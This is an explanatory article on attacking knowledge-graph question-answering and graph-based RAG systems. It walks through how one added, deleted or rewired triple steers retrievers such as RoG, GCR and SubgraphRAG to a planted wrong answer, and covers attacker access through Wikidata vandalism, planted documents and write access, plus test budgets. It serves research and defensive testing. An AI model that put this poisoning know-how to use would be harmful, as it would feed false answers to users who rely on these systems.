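# Adversarial manipulation of knowledge graphs for question answering

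## Knowledge graphs and the systems that answer questions from them

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each stored as a labelled link between two things, such as a film and its director or a town and its state. The phrase dates from at least 1972 and became common after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Amazon, Microsoft, LinkedIn and several banks have built their own. Of the many systems that answer questions from these graphs, some follow links from the thing named in the question and return what they reach. Others pass the links they find to a language model, which writes the answer. In adversarial manipulation, someone adds a false link, removes a true one or moves one end of a link to a different thing, so that a system working as designed gives a different answer.

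Researchers have never settled on a strict definition of a knowledge graph. In their tutorial *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define it broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, in which nodes represent entities and edges represent relations between them.

### A small graph of films and countries

Eight facts are enough to show the vocabulary.

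| Head entity | Relation | Tail entity |
|---|---|---|
| *Jaws* | filmed in | Martha's Vineyard |
| Martha's Vineyard | located in | Massachusetts |
| *Manchester by the Sea* | filmed in | Manchester |
| Manchester | located in | Massachusetts |
| Massachusetts | part of | United States |
| *Manchester by the Sea* | directed by | Kenneth Lonergan |
| Kenneth Lonergan | citizen of | United States |
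| England | part of | United Kingdom |

Each row is a triple, which is one edge of the graph, pointing from the head entity to the tail entity and labelled with the relation. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on these systems, writes the graph as $G = (E, R, T)$, where $E$ is the set of entities, $R$ the set of relations and $T$ the set of triples.

Suppose someone asks in which country the crew of *Jaws* shot the film. *Jaws* is the topic entity, the one the question names and the point from which retrieval starts. Three edges lead from it to an answer:

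*Jaws* → filmed in → Martha's Vineyard → located in → Massachusetts → part of → United States

That chain is a reasoning path, and because it has three edges, the question needs three "hops". The relation path is the same chain without the entities: (filmed in, located in, part of). It works as a template that can start from another entity. From *Manchester by the Sea*, it leads through Manchester and Massachusetts to the United States again. The entities and edges that such a chain has to cross are called bridges. Both films share the edge from Massachusetts to the United States as a bridge, so if it is deleted, neither film's filming locations lead to a country any more.

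*Manchester by the Sea* is also connected to the United States through its director's citizenship. This path leads to the right country but is unreliable, because directors often work abroad. If the Massachusetts edge were missing, a system could follow this path and still be scored as correct, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the system used the right path.

The degree of a node is the number of edges attached to it. Massachusetts has the highest degree here, with three. A hub is a node whose degree is far higher than that of most others. This graph is too small to have one, but in a graph of all films the United States would be a hub, with edges from thousands of places and people.

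### Graphs that people edit directly

Wikidata, launched in 2012 and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, is the best-known open graph. Volunteers and their bots edit it, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million items and other records. It has rules about what a fact should look like. For example, a territory should normally have only one capital. Wikidata accepts edits that break these rules and flags them, but somebody then has to notice the flag.

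Freebase was a similar project, open to the public from 2007. It had about 2.4 billion facts in January 2014, and Google, its owner, took it offline in 2016. Researchers still use old copies because the most popular test questions depend on them. An experiment that plants a false fact in one of these copies cannot show how long the same edit would survive on a live site, where volunteers could revert it.

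By contrast, SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms and their relations used by health record systems, is tightly controlled. Outsiders submit requests to SNOMED International, the one organisation that maintains it, whose editors apply a written guide and release a new edition every month. The release notes in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) record that editors withdrew eleven "awaiting a procedure" entries because these describe administration rather than medicine. The notes also name the staff who approved the document. To plant a false relation, an attacker would have to get it past the editors or tamper with a copy that a hospital had already downloaded.

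### Graphs that a language model extracts from documents

Most organisations have documents but no knowledge graph. A language model can build a graph from those documents, which can then be used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of looking up material for a question and putting it in the model's prompt. RAG that draws its material from a graph is called graph-based RAG. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known such system, Microsoft GraphRAG, in *From Local to Global*.

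The system first splits the documents into chunks. Edge and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), each overlapping the next by 100. Longer chunks need fewer calls to the model and cost less, but the model misses more of the information that appears early in each chunk.

The model next reads every chunk and lists the entities it finds and the relations between them, with a short description of each. In the paper's worked example, a passage reports that shares of the chipmaker NeoChip rose in their first week of trading and that a firm named Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016. From this the model produces two entities and one relation, described as "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded." The passage doesn't state when the ownership ended. The model reasonably inferred it, and the graph stores this inference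 in the same way as the facts stated in the passage.

Many chunks mention the same entities, so the system has to merge duplicates. Edge and colleagues matched names by exact spelling. When several chunks yield the same relation, the system stores it as one edge, weighted by the number of repeats. Exact matching can wrongly merge Manchester in England and Manchester in Massachusetts into a single node. Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GraphRAG*, avoid some of these errors by linking each mention to an entry in an outside reference list and merging only mentions that share an entry, although the linking step can also choose the wrong entry.

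The system then uses an algorithm named Leiden to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves. Leiden divides those communities again until they split no further, and at each level every node belongs to exactly one community. The language model writes a summary of each community, but it can read only 8,000 tokens at once in these experiments. For the smallest communities, the system therefore adds edges to the model's input one by one, starting with those whose two ends have the highest combined degree, until the space runs out. If a community is too big to fit, the system leaves out facts about obscure entities.

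Edge and colleagues ran the process on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts, using GPT-4 Turbo to extract the graph. It took 281 minutes and produced 8,564 nodes and 20,691 edges, so each node had nearly five edges attached on average. There were 34 summaries at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest. A larger set of news articles gave 15,754 nodes but only 19,520 edges, with about two and a half attached to each node. Graphs of this type can be sparse, and in a sparse graph a single extra edge makes up a larger share of the system's information about an entity.

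To corrupt a graph built from text, an attacker can write a document containing a false claim and hope that the claim survives extraction and merging. This is harder to control than editing the graph's edges directly, which attackers usually cannot do, but it requires no access to the graph.

### Two stages of answering

Whatever the graph's origin, a system with a language model answers in two stages. Zhao and colleagues write them as

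$$G_q = \text{Retriever}(q; G), \qquad a = f_\theta(q, G_q)$$

Given a question $q$, the retriever selects a small part $G_q$ of the full graph $G$. It may select facts by similarity of wording, by following paths, or by scoring triples one at a time. The generator $f_\theta$, a language model, takes the question and the selected facts, usually written out as text, and produces the answer $a$.

Microsoft GraphRAG has two versions of this. For broad questions about a whole collection, it has the model answer from batches of community summaries and rate each partial answer for helpfulness from 0 to 100, then combines the best answers. For questions about particular entities, it gives the model the entities, relations, text chunks and summaries closest to the question (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *GraphRAG under Fire*). Most published attacks target the second type of question, because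 it has a definite answer that an attacker can try to replace.

An attacker who wants a system to give a chosen wrong answer must get a false fact through both stages. The retriever must select it from among thousands of others, and the generator must then use it instead of the true facts retrieved with it or what the model learned in training. The probabilities of passing each stage multiply. If the retriever selected a false triple for 90% of questions and the generator used it in half of those cases, 45% of answers would change. Zhao and colleagues found that false triples passed retrieval more readily than generation, so much of the protection depends on the language model.

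The two-stage rule has exceptions. Older systems turn the question into a formal database query and return the result with no model to check it, so a false edge on the queried path goes straight into the answer. An attacker who wants any failure, rather than a particular wrong answer, only has to crowd the true facts out of the limited space that retrieval fills. The generator does not have to accept a false fact. Removing a fact also acts on retrieval alone, though the generator may make up for the loss. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026), which proposes measuring each stage separately, reports from a small trial that a capable model can answer from memory when retrieval misses the evidence. The user then sees a correct answer and no sign that the graph failed, and an attack on the graph can look weaker than it was.

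### The usual test questions

Studies of graphs that people edit mostly use two question sets over Freebase. The WebQSP test set has 1,628 questions, of which about two thirds need one hop and the rest need two. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) contains harder questions built from those in WebQSP. Its test set has 3,531 questions, and about a fifth need three or more hops.

Zhao and colleagues used published versions of both datasets in which every question comes with its own excerpt of Freebase, about 4,200 triples around the topic entity. This is convenient, but it means that a false edge about Massachusetts in one excerpt cannot affect other questions, whereas in a shared graph it would reach every question whose path runs through Massachusetts.

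The answer keys for these popular datasets are also unreliable. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) rated only 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP answers and 49.33% of 300 sampled CWQ answers as correct. Some labels were outdated or wrong, and some questions were badly posed. A drop in accuracy after an attack is therefore measured against a faulty key, so it is safer to check whether the system gave the specific wrong answer that the attacker planted.

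Researchers often use three other question sets for graphs built from text. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are similar, but each comes with the chain of Wikidata triples that leads to its answer. MuSiQue combines single-step questions into questions of two to four steps. Its annotations show which questions depend on the same relation, and Liang and colleagues used them to find questions that one false relation might corrupt together.

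### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

Knowledge graphs contain many false and missing facts even when nobody has tampered with them. Hogan and colleagues explain that graphs represent incomplete information by leaving out the edge. A missing edge can therefore mean that the fact is untrue, that nobody has entered it yet, or that somebody deleted it, and the graph looks the same in all three cases.

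Automatic extraction also introduces errors. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues list three kinds: plausible facts that the source text does not support, relation labels that change from one run to the next, and too many relations of the kinds shown in the prompt's examples. Nishida and colleagues found that the quality of extracted triples can become the bottleneck for the whole system, and that small models trained for the task produced cleaner triples than a large model given a few examples.

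A deliberate edit can look the same as these mistakes, but the attacker chooses where to put it. Extraction errors occur wherever the model misread the text, and most of a graph's edges are irrelevant to any given question. An attacker starts from the question, works out which path the system is likely to follow, and places a false edge there that leads to a wrong answer of the right type. A system's tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will withstand an attack.

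### One false edge

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single link. The question is which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in, and the false link connects Manchester to England. With the labels of the table above, the new triple would be (Manchester, located in, England). Leaving aside the route through the director's citizenship, the graph then contains two paths from the film to a country, both through the place of filming:

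*Manchester by the Sea* → filmed in → Manchester → located in → Massachusetts → part of → United States

*Manchester by the Sea* → filmed in → Manchester → located in → England → part of → United Kingdom

A system that follows the second path answers "the United Kingdom". Only one of the path's three edges is false. The attacker added it between existing entities, using an existing relation, and deleted nothing. The edge looks plausible because England does have a Manchester. A careless volunteer or an extraction model could have added the same edge by accident.

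Both paths follow the same relation path (filmed in, located in, part of), so a retriever that searches for it has no basis for ranking the true one higher and will probably return both. The generator must then choose between them. If the model learned in training that the film is set in Massachusetts, it may well reject the second path. If the question were instead about a little-known local film, or a supplier in a company's private records, the model would have no knowledge of its own to contradict that path.

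## How retrieval selects paths, and what one changed edge does

How the retriever selects facts determines whether the false link between Manchester and England reaches the language model. The same edit can give one system two conflicting answers, push a true fact out of another system's prompt, and have no effect on a third.

Three edits to the small graph of films and countries show why. In each case, the question is which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in.

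- The addition inserts the false triple (Manchester, located in, England).
- The deletion removes the true triple (Manchester, located in, Massachusetts).
- The rewiring moves the tail of that true triple from Massachusetts to England, which removes the true fact and adds the false one in a single step.

### Following a predicted relation path

In RoG, which Luo, Li and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), a language model (Llama 2 Chat 7B, fine-tuned for the task) reads the question and predicts the three relation paths most likely to lead to the answer. A search then follows each path through the graph, starting at the topic entity. At each step, it takes every edge from the current entity that has the next relation in the path. RoG gives the generator all the chains that complete a path, with no limit on their number.

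The model learned which relation paths work from the shortest paths between questions and answers in the training data. For a new question, it predicts the plans from the wording alone. Editing the graph after training therefore can't change the plans, but it can change which entities they lead to.

Suppose RoG predicts two useful plans for the film: a filming plan (filmed in, located in, part of) and a director plan (directed by, citizen of).

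| Graph | Filming plan leads to | Director plan leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | United States | United States |
| After the addition | United States and United Kingdom | United States |
| After the deletion | nothing | United States |
| After the rewiring | United Kingdom | United States |

After the addition, the search follows both "located in" edges. After the deletion, the filming plan stops at Manchester, and RoG has no step for making a new plan. The only evidence left is the director's citizenship, which happens to give the right country. After the rewiring, the two plans lead to different answers, and the plan that fits the question leads to the wrong one.

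Conflicting results like these are normal for RoG, even on an unaltered graph. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which stadium is home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. The plan leads to the St. Louis Cardinals and then to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, so the model has to choose. When Luo and colleagues skipped the model and returned every answer the paths led to, precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) fell from 75% to 47% on WebQSP and from 58% to 19% on CWQ. A planted path adds one more wrong path to the many already retrieved, but the generator routinely discards a lot of those.

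### Limiting the model to paths that exist

GCR, short for graph-constrained reasoning, searches first and lets a model choose afterwards. As Luo, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), a breadth-first search collects every path within a fixed number of hops of the topic entity, two in their experiments. GCR stores these paths as text in a prefix tree, a structure that lists, for any partly written path, what may come next. A specially trained Llama 3.1 8B then writes out paths $w$ for the question $q$, one token at a time:

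$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_i P_\phi(w_i \mid q, w_{1:i-1})\; C(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})$$

Here $P_\phi$ is the model's own probability for the next token, and $C$ is 1 if that token continues a stored path and 0 otherwise. GCR keeps the ten most probable paths, each with a suggested answer, and a general model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o mini in the paper) uses them to produce the final answer.

Luo and colleagues call a reasoning path faithful if it exists in the graph, and by this measure GCR scores 100%. They argue that facts in knowledge graphs are usually verified. That may be fair for an untouched graph, but after the addition, the path from the film through Manchester to England also counts as faithful. The constraint stops the model from inventing facts, but it doesn't filter out false facts that someone has added to the graph.

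After the deletion, $C$ is 0 for the correct path to Massachusetts, so the specialised model can't write that path, even if it learned Manchester's location in training. With the edge rewired, England is the only continuation it can write after "located in", however low a probability it assigns to England. The constraint doesn't apply to the general model at the end, which may still correct the error.

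GCR's search is also limited to two hops from the film, so the filming path stops at Massachusetts and the general model has to supply the country itself. The only path that reaches a country within two hops runs through the director. Changing (Massachusetts, part of, United States) would therefore have no effect on GCR here, although it would break RoG's three-step filming plan.

The film has only four paths within two hops, so they all fit among the ten. A Freebase entity can have far more, and a false path to which the model assigns a high probability can then take a true path's place. Raising the limit can make room for the true path, but it also adds noise, which lowered the overall score when Luo and colleagues went from 10 paths to 20. If an operator builds the prefix tree in advance, neither a false edge nor its later correction takes effect until someone rebuilds the tree.

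### Scoring triples one at a time

SubgraphRAG, the system in *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024), retrieves individual triples rather than paths. It scores each triple around the topic entity separately and keeps the top $K$. The default is $K = 100$, about 2.3% of the candidates. A small neural network computes each score from the wording of the question and the triple, and from features that describe the triple's position relative to the topic entity.

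To compute these features, SubgraphRAG gives the topic entity the value 1 and every other entity 0. In each round, an entity $e$ takes the average value of the entities that point to it:

$$s_e^{(l+1)} = \text{mean}\{\, s_{e'}^{(l)} : (e', r, e) \in G \,\}$$

SubgraphRAG does the same against the direction of the edges, and the network receives the values from all rounds.

In the film graph, Manchester gets the value 1 after one round. Massachusetts gets 0.5 after two, because Martha's Vineyard also points to it and contributes 0. If somebody adds the false edge, England gets 1 after two rounds because nothing else points to it, so the false destination has a higher value than the true one. The edit also connects the true triple (England, part of, United Kingdom) to the film, and that triple now starts two steps away.

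How far the scores move depends on the trained network. The scores below are invented to illustrate the effect, and they change only where the features change. The retriever keeps four triples, shown in bold. The two triples about *Jaws* score too low to matter.

| Triple | Unedited | Addition | Deletion | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manchester by the Sea*, filmed in, Manchester | **0.95** | **0.95** | **0.95** | **0.95** |
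| Manchester, located in, Massachusetts | **0.80** | **0.80** | – | – |
| Massachusetts, part of, United States | **0.70** | 0.70 | **0.45** | **0.45** |
| Kenneth Lonergan, citizen of, United States | **0.40** | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 |
| *Manchester by the Sea*, directed by, Kenneth Lonergan | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.30 |
| Manchester, located in, England | – | **0.85** | – | **0.85** |
| England, part of, United Kingdom | 0.10 | **0.75** | 0.10 | **0.75** |

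After the addition, the triple linking Massachusetts to the United States is still in the graph, so a check for missing facts would find nothing wrong. The triple still scores 0.70, but it has dropped from third place to fifth because the false triple and the true triple about England now rank above it. The generator now gets a complete path to the United Kingdom and a path that stops at Massachusetts, and the United States doesn't appear in the prompt.

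The rewiring leaves the United States in the prompt because removing a true triple freed a place there. But nothing retrieved connects the film to Massachusetts any more, so a generator that relies on the prompt has no basis for preferring the United States. The deletion brings the whole route through the director into the prompt.

A budget of 100 triples leaves more room than a budget of four, but the retriever still has to choose from thousands of candidates. Li and colleagues used the triples on the shortest paths from question to answer as a rough guide to which ones matter. Their retriever found 95% of these triples for one-hop WebQSP questions, but only 63% for CWQ questions of three or more hops. Triples far from the topic entity are often near the cut-off or already below it, so they are probably the easiest to displace. Stronger models can use a larger budget. With GPT-4o mini, going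 from 100 to 500 triples raised the share of CWQ questions with at least one correct answer from 62% to 65%. A larger budget would restore displaced facts, but it would also admit any false ones that had ranked below the cut-off.

SubgraphRAG also handles added edges easily. It stores text representations of entities and relations separately, so it can score a new edge made from existing entities and relations without any preparation.

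### Charging for every edge

G-Retriever, which He, Tian and colleagues presented in *G-Retriever* (2024), requires the retrieved facts to be connected. It ranks entities and edges by how similar their text is to the question. The top $k$ entities get prizes from $k$ down to 1, the top edges get prizes in the same way, and everything else gets zero. It then looks for the connected subgraph $S$, with entities $V_S$ and edges $E_S$, that maximises

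$$\sum_{n \in V_S} \text{prize}(n) + \sum_{e \in E_S} \text{prize}(e) - C_e\,|E_S|$$

where $C_e$ is the cost of each edge. For WebQSP, He and colleagues gave prizes to three entities and five edges and set the cost at 0.5. This cut the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18.

Suppose the film has a prize of 3, the United States 2 and the United Kingdom 1, ignoring edge prizes for now. The route to the United States through the director has two edges and scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The route through the place of filming has three edges and scores 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5, so the retriever picks the director route.

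The addition makes the United Kingdom reachable, but the route takes three edges, whose total cost of 1.5 exceeds the prize of 1, so the false edge stays out of the prompt. If the United Kingdom had ranked second, with a prize of 2, retrieval would have included the route. The deletion and the rewiring don't change what is retrieved either, because the chosen route doesn't use the edge they alter. Deleting the director's citizenship edge would force a detour through Massachusetts, which would improve the evidence.

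Edge prizes make added edges more dangerous. In the WebQSP version, an edge's text is only the name of its relation, so a false "located in" edge matches the question as well as a true one. Even the lowest edge prize exceeds the edge cost of 0.5. Only five edges get prizes, so a false edge can displace a true one from that group.

Because the subgraph has to be connected, G-Retriever includes low-scoring entities when they link high-scoring ones. He et al. consider this an advantage over choosing triples in isolation, and it often is when the graph has not been tampered with. But a false edge that directly joins two entities with prizes incurs a smaller penalty than a true chain between them. The retriever will then drop the true chain unless the prizes along it are high enough to justify keeping it.

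The method also misses most shortest-path triples even without an attack. When Li and colleagues tested it, the subgraphs contained only 29% of these triples on WebQSP and 18% on CWQ. Deleting a fact that the retriever would have missed anyway has no direct effect. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) still uses the same prize-and-cost step to cut down large graphs before further retrieval, so a false edge that this step leaves out does not reach the later retrieval.

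### Letting a language model choose the next edge

In *Think-on-Graph* (2023), a language model guides the search. It first identifies the topic entity. In each round, the system lists the relations attached to the current entities, and the model keeps the most promising paths, up to a fixed number $N$. The system then looks up the entities at the other end of the chosen relations, and the model cuts the list to $N$ again. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) classifies this as beam search and adds that the model judges after every round whether it has enough information to answer.

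The model selects relations before entities. The false edge does not change the list of relations, because Manchester already has a "located in" relation. It affects the search only when the model has to choose between Massachusetts and England. If $N$ is 1, the search keeps only one of them, and choosing England sends the rest of the search to the United Kingdom. With a larger $N$, the search can keep both.

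After the deletion, "located in" is missing from Manchester's list. The model may explore the director instead, or classify the information it has as sufficient and stop. After the rewiring, the expected relation is present, with England as the only candidate. The model can check England only against its own memory.

The search can follow edges in both directions, so a new edge affects the neighbourhoods of both its ends. A false edge in the first round can redirect every later round, while one in the third has no effect if the model stops after the second. The model can also avoid a false edge by discarding its relation. In an example from *Think-on-Graph 2.0* (2024), the model drops a runner's place of birth because it is unlikely to help with a question about athletic performance, so it would not have read a false birthplace. This later version also selects entities using text retrieved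 alongside the graph, so a false edge has to fit documents that the attacker may not control.

Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRunner*, object to step-by-step search because the model may invent a relation and nobody finds out until the system tries to follow it. Their system plans the entire route and checks that its node types and edge types exist and fit together before running the search. This check catches the model's mistakes, but a false edge between Manchester and England passes because its type is ordinary.

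### Competition, silence and detours

Under all these rules, an added edge competes with the true fact, which stays in the graph. If the retriever has no cap, as in RoG, the true fact normally stays in the prompt too, where the generator may detect the conflict. With a cap, the added edge can push the true fact out of the prompt.

After an edge is deleted, retrieval may follow another path to an answer, if one exists. When there is no other path, the system often answers anyway. Li and colleagues looked at questions whose answers were missing from the graph, though nobody had deleted them. SubgraphRAG with Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 19% of these on WebQSP and 29% on CWQ, compared with 2% and 7% when the answer was in the graph. RoG, with its own Llama 2 model, never declined. A switch to another path is harder to spot, because a real path in the graph still supports the answer.

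Rewiring an edge plants a false fact and removes the true one that would have contradicted it. To do this, the attacker must be able to change an existing fact, which needs more access than adding one.

An edit has none of these effects if it lies outside the part of the graph that the retriever explores. The retriever may limit its search by the number of hops, the number of triples or a penalty per edge. LightRAG, another graph-based RAG system, retrieves only the direct neighbours of the entities it matches to the question, according to TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues, so it doesn't retrieve a false edge two steps away.

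Glybovets and Makarov (2026), in *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs*, make such limits explicit. Their method uses the question both to choose where to start and at each step, whereas many systems, including those that use personalized PageRank, use it only to choose where to start. Matched entities start with an activation of up to 1. At each step, the amount passed on is 0.7 times the similarity between the next entity's description and the question. The process runs for three rounds and ignores increases of 0.01 or less. At most 30 entities and 30 chains go to the language model.

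If every entity along a chain has a similarity of 0.6, the third one receives an activation of about 0.07 and remains a candidate. At a similarity of 0.2, it would receive about 0.003, and the search would not reach it. The calculation ignores the relation's label, so a false edge passes on activation whatever its label, as long as the description of the entity at the other end suits the question. An edit that had no effect on one question may therefore change the answer to another, even when both questions start from the same entity.

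## Setting up a test: access, budget and measures of success

In the edits to the film graph, the attacker could change any triple at will, but few real attackers can. Before a test, the tester has to decide what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, how many changes to allow and what counts as success. These choices can change the main result by tens of percentage points even when the system stays the same.

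### Public editing

Attackers have three main ways to reach a graph. They can edit a public graph, plant documents that the system will index, or write to the stored graph after indexing. Public editing is the best documented, because Wikidata records every edit.

Volunteers can't check every edit to Wikidata. When people made about 200,000 edits a day, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, calculated that spending five seconds on each would take 277 hours daily. Wikidata now receives about ten edits a second, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025). Software helps by ranking edits by how likely they are to need reverting. To catch 99% of the vandalism, patrollers would have to read 55% of edits with ORES, the tool in use when the paper was written, and 29% with the model the paper introduces.

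These percentages count an edit as vandalism only if somebody reverted it, so they omit vandalism that nobody noticed. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015) provide a basis for a rough estimate of how much that could be in *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases*. Among 24 million manual edits, they found 103,205 that administrators and other trusted users had rolled back. They also read 1,000 edits that had attracted no attention and judged 11 to be vandalism. If that share held throughout, about 260,000 cases had gone unnoticed, more than twice the number caught. Eleven cases are a small sample, but even at half that rate, more vandalism would have been missed than caught. About 40% of the known vandalism affected structured content, such as triples and links to Wikipedia articles, and the rest mostly affected labels and descriptions.

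The type of edit also matters. Trokhymovych and colleagues counted how often editors reverted each type, covering both facts and text:

| Type of edit | Share reverted | Share made anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 11% | 7% |
| Change | 29% | 24% |
| Removal | 35% | 14% |

The shares of reverted edits are higher in this table than in Wikidata as a whole, because the dataset keeps every reverted edit that passed its filters but only a sample of the others. The ranking of edit types is still informative. Zhao and colleagues allow their attacker only to add triples, partly because they believe that Wikidata requires extra permissions for changing or deleting facts. The table includes changes and removals by anonymous editors, which suggests that it does not. Their second reason, that additions attract less attention, fits the data better, although additions may also be reverted less often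 because more of them are correct.

None of these studies reports how long a false Wikidata triple survives. Trokhymovych and colleagues say only that vandalism of non-English text lasts more than twice as long as vandalism of English text. The nearest absolute figures come from English Wikipedia. Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, found a median time to correction of four minutes, though some subtle vandalism lasted for months or years. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) covers 18 months of later edits and reports that about 35% of reverts took more than half an hour, a figure that excludes edits nobody reverted. An obscure Wikidata item probably has fewer people watching it than a Wikipedia article, so false triples may survive longer than these times.

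### Vandalism that reached search panels and voice assistants

A quick revert doesn't help if another system has already copied the false fact. At 09:47 GMT on 12 August 2026, somebody edited the Wikipedia article on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to say that he had been killed. An editor corrected it at 10:29, according to the timeline in InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Business Insider. By then Google Search had picked up the edit and was showing a date of death next to Altman's name. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google said nobody there had made the change by hand and that when people vandalise public sources, "this can affect the information that appears in Search". Several temporary accounts then put the claim back, and Wikipedia restricted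 editing of the page, *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports. The restriction requires an account at least four days old with at least ten edits, which would not delay a patient attacker for long.

The closest case to a false triple happened in 2017, when somebody changed the national anthem in Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria and iPhone users who asked Siri for the anthem got the pop song "Despacito". Trokhymovych and colleagues cite this as their example of what one bad edit can do. Search Engine Land's *Google’s reliance on Wikipedia makes it vulnerable to search pranks* describes a 2018 case in which Google's panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" as an ideology after a prank on Wikipedia.

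How long users saw the false material depended on how the downstream system copied it. Siri intermittently showed an obscene picture for Donald Trump during an edit war of about two hours. A Wikipedia administrator told iMore (*Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*) that Siri seemed to be reading the article in real time, so each correction also reached users. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer* reports that Siri gave an offensive answer to "What is an Indian?" for about two months, apparently from a stored copy of an edit made in June 2017. Wikipedia editors removed vandalism from an article about a 1916 explosion within about six minutes, but the search engines DuckDuckGo and Qwant still showed it twelve days later, according to flyingpenguin's *Wikipedia Vandalism on “Black Tom” Entry* (2022).

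Many systems work from periodic snapshots, and a false fact stays in a snapshot until the operator loads a newer one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that an attacker could time a Wikipedia edit to within an hour, on average, of the moment the snapshot captures the page. A tester should therefore record how often the system refreshes its copy of the graph. An experiment on a frozen copy reasonably approximates the period between two refreshes.

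These cases prove that a public edit can reach an answer, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. All of the edits were crude, which is why people noticed them and journalists wrote about them. An edit that moved a small town to the wrong county would be unlikely to make the news. The panels and assistants also appear to have shown the stored fact unchanged, without a language model that might have rejected it.

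### Planted documents and write access

When a system builds its graph from text, the attacker's easiest target is often the text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that an attacker can insert any text by editing the sources a system collects, such as Wikipedia pages. This is more realistic for a system that indexes web pages or customers' emails, which continually takes in text from strangers, than for one that indexes signed contracts. The systems in their benchmark also retrieve text directly, without first extracting claims from it to build a graph, so their attack success rates don't carry over to graphs.

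A test on a small collection in which each fact appears once will make a system look more vulnerable than it would be in use, if the real collection repeats its important facts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, one attack made GPT-4o mini give the planted answer to 81% of the targeted questions. The rate fell to 20% after they added more texts containing the correct answers, and to 5% with a still larger addition.

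Write access to the stored graph is the strongest kind of access. An outsider would need a stolen database password or an employee's help to get it, but after that no volunteer reviews the edit and no extraction model can garble it. Private graphs have no public edit history, so it is much harder to estimate how often such attacks happen. Zhao and colleagues describe their attacker as someone editing an open graph, but in the experiment they inserted the false triples directly into stored excerpts of Freebase. Their results are therefore closer to what an attacker with write access could achieve. Such an attacker could also delete and rewire edges, so a test of write access that only adds edges covers only part of the threat.

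### What the attacker knows

A test should state separately whether the attacker knows the graph, the questions, the true answers, the retriever and the language model. Zhao and colleagues' attacker can read the whole graph and knows the exact question, but doesn't know the true answer and never sees the system's output. They call this a black-box setting, meaning that the attacker can't look inside the system. However, they used RoG's published model to predict which relation paths to imitate, so when the target is RoG, the attacker has the same path predictor as the victim. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is allowed in a black-box setting because the attacker never touches the running system. It still gives the attack an advantage against RoG that it may not have against a system whose path predictor is private.

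An attacker who doesn't know the true answer may choose a "wrong" answer that is actually correct. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest plausible wrong answers, but nearly half of the WebQSP questions have more than one correct answer, and 12% have ten or more. The tester has the answer key and should use it to remove cases where the suggested answer is correct, even if the imagined attacker couldn't.

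Attacks most commonly assume that the attacker knows the question. Of the 13 attacks on text retrieval that Zhang and colleagues compared, ten require the attacker to know the targeted question, six require access to the retriever's parameters, and only one requires access to the contents of the database. In a conversation, though, many systems rewrite the user's question before searching, and Zhang and colleagues found that this made the attacks less effective. A tester who plants facts for one wording of a question should ask it in several other wordings.

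### Setting the budget

The budget for graph edits is normally a number of triples per question. Zhao and colleagues allow four triples for each of five wrong answers, so up to 20 per question. That is roughly 0.5% of an excerpt of about 4,200 triples.

That percentage makes the attack look smaller than it is, because 20 false edges may outnumber the true ones on the relevant path. A budget of 20 per question also allows up to 32,560 false triples across all 1,628 WebQSP questions. In a single shared graph, these might interfere with each other or be easier to spot. It is more useful to report the edits per question, the total edits as a share of the whole graph, and the false edges as a share of the edges at the nodes they touch.

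Heindorf and colleagues found that registered accounts used for vandalism made 6.4 such edits on average, and anonymous addresses made 1.7. A test of public editing that needs 20 edits to change one answer would therefore require an unusually persistent attacker. However, these averages cover only the careless vandals who were caught, and a determined attacker could use many accounts.

For planted documents, the tester should count both the documents and the words added or changed. Changing ten words in a collection of a million affects only 0.001% of the text, but if those words rename the town where a film was shot, they can change a bridge that many questions depend on. The results should therefore report the number of edges that differ after indexing alongside the number of words.

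### Measures of success

Suppose an attacker targets $N$ questions. For question $i$, let $A_i$ be the set of true answers, $\hat{A}_i$ the wrong answers the attacker wants to plant, and $P_i$ the answers the system gives after the attack. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

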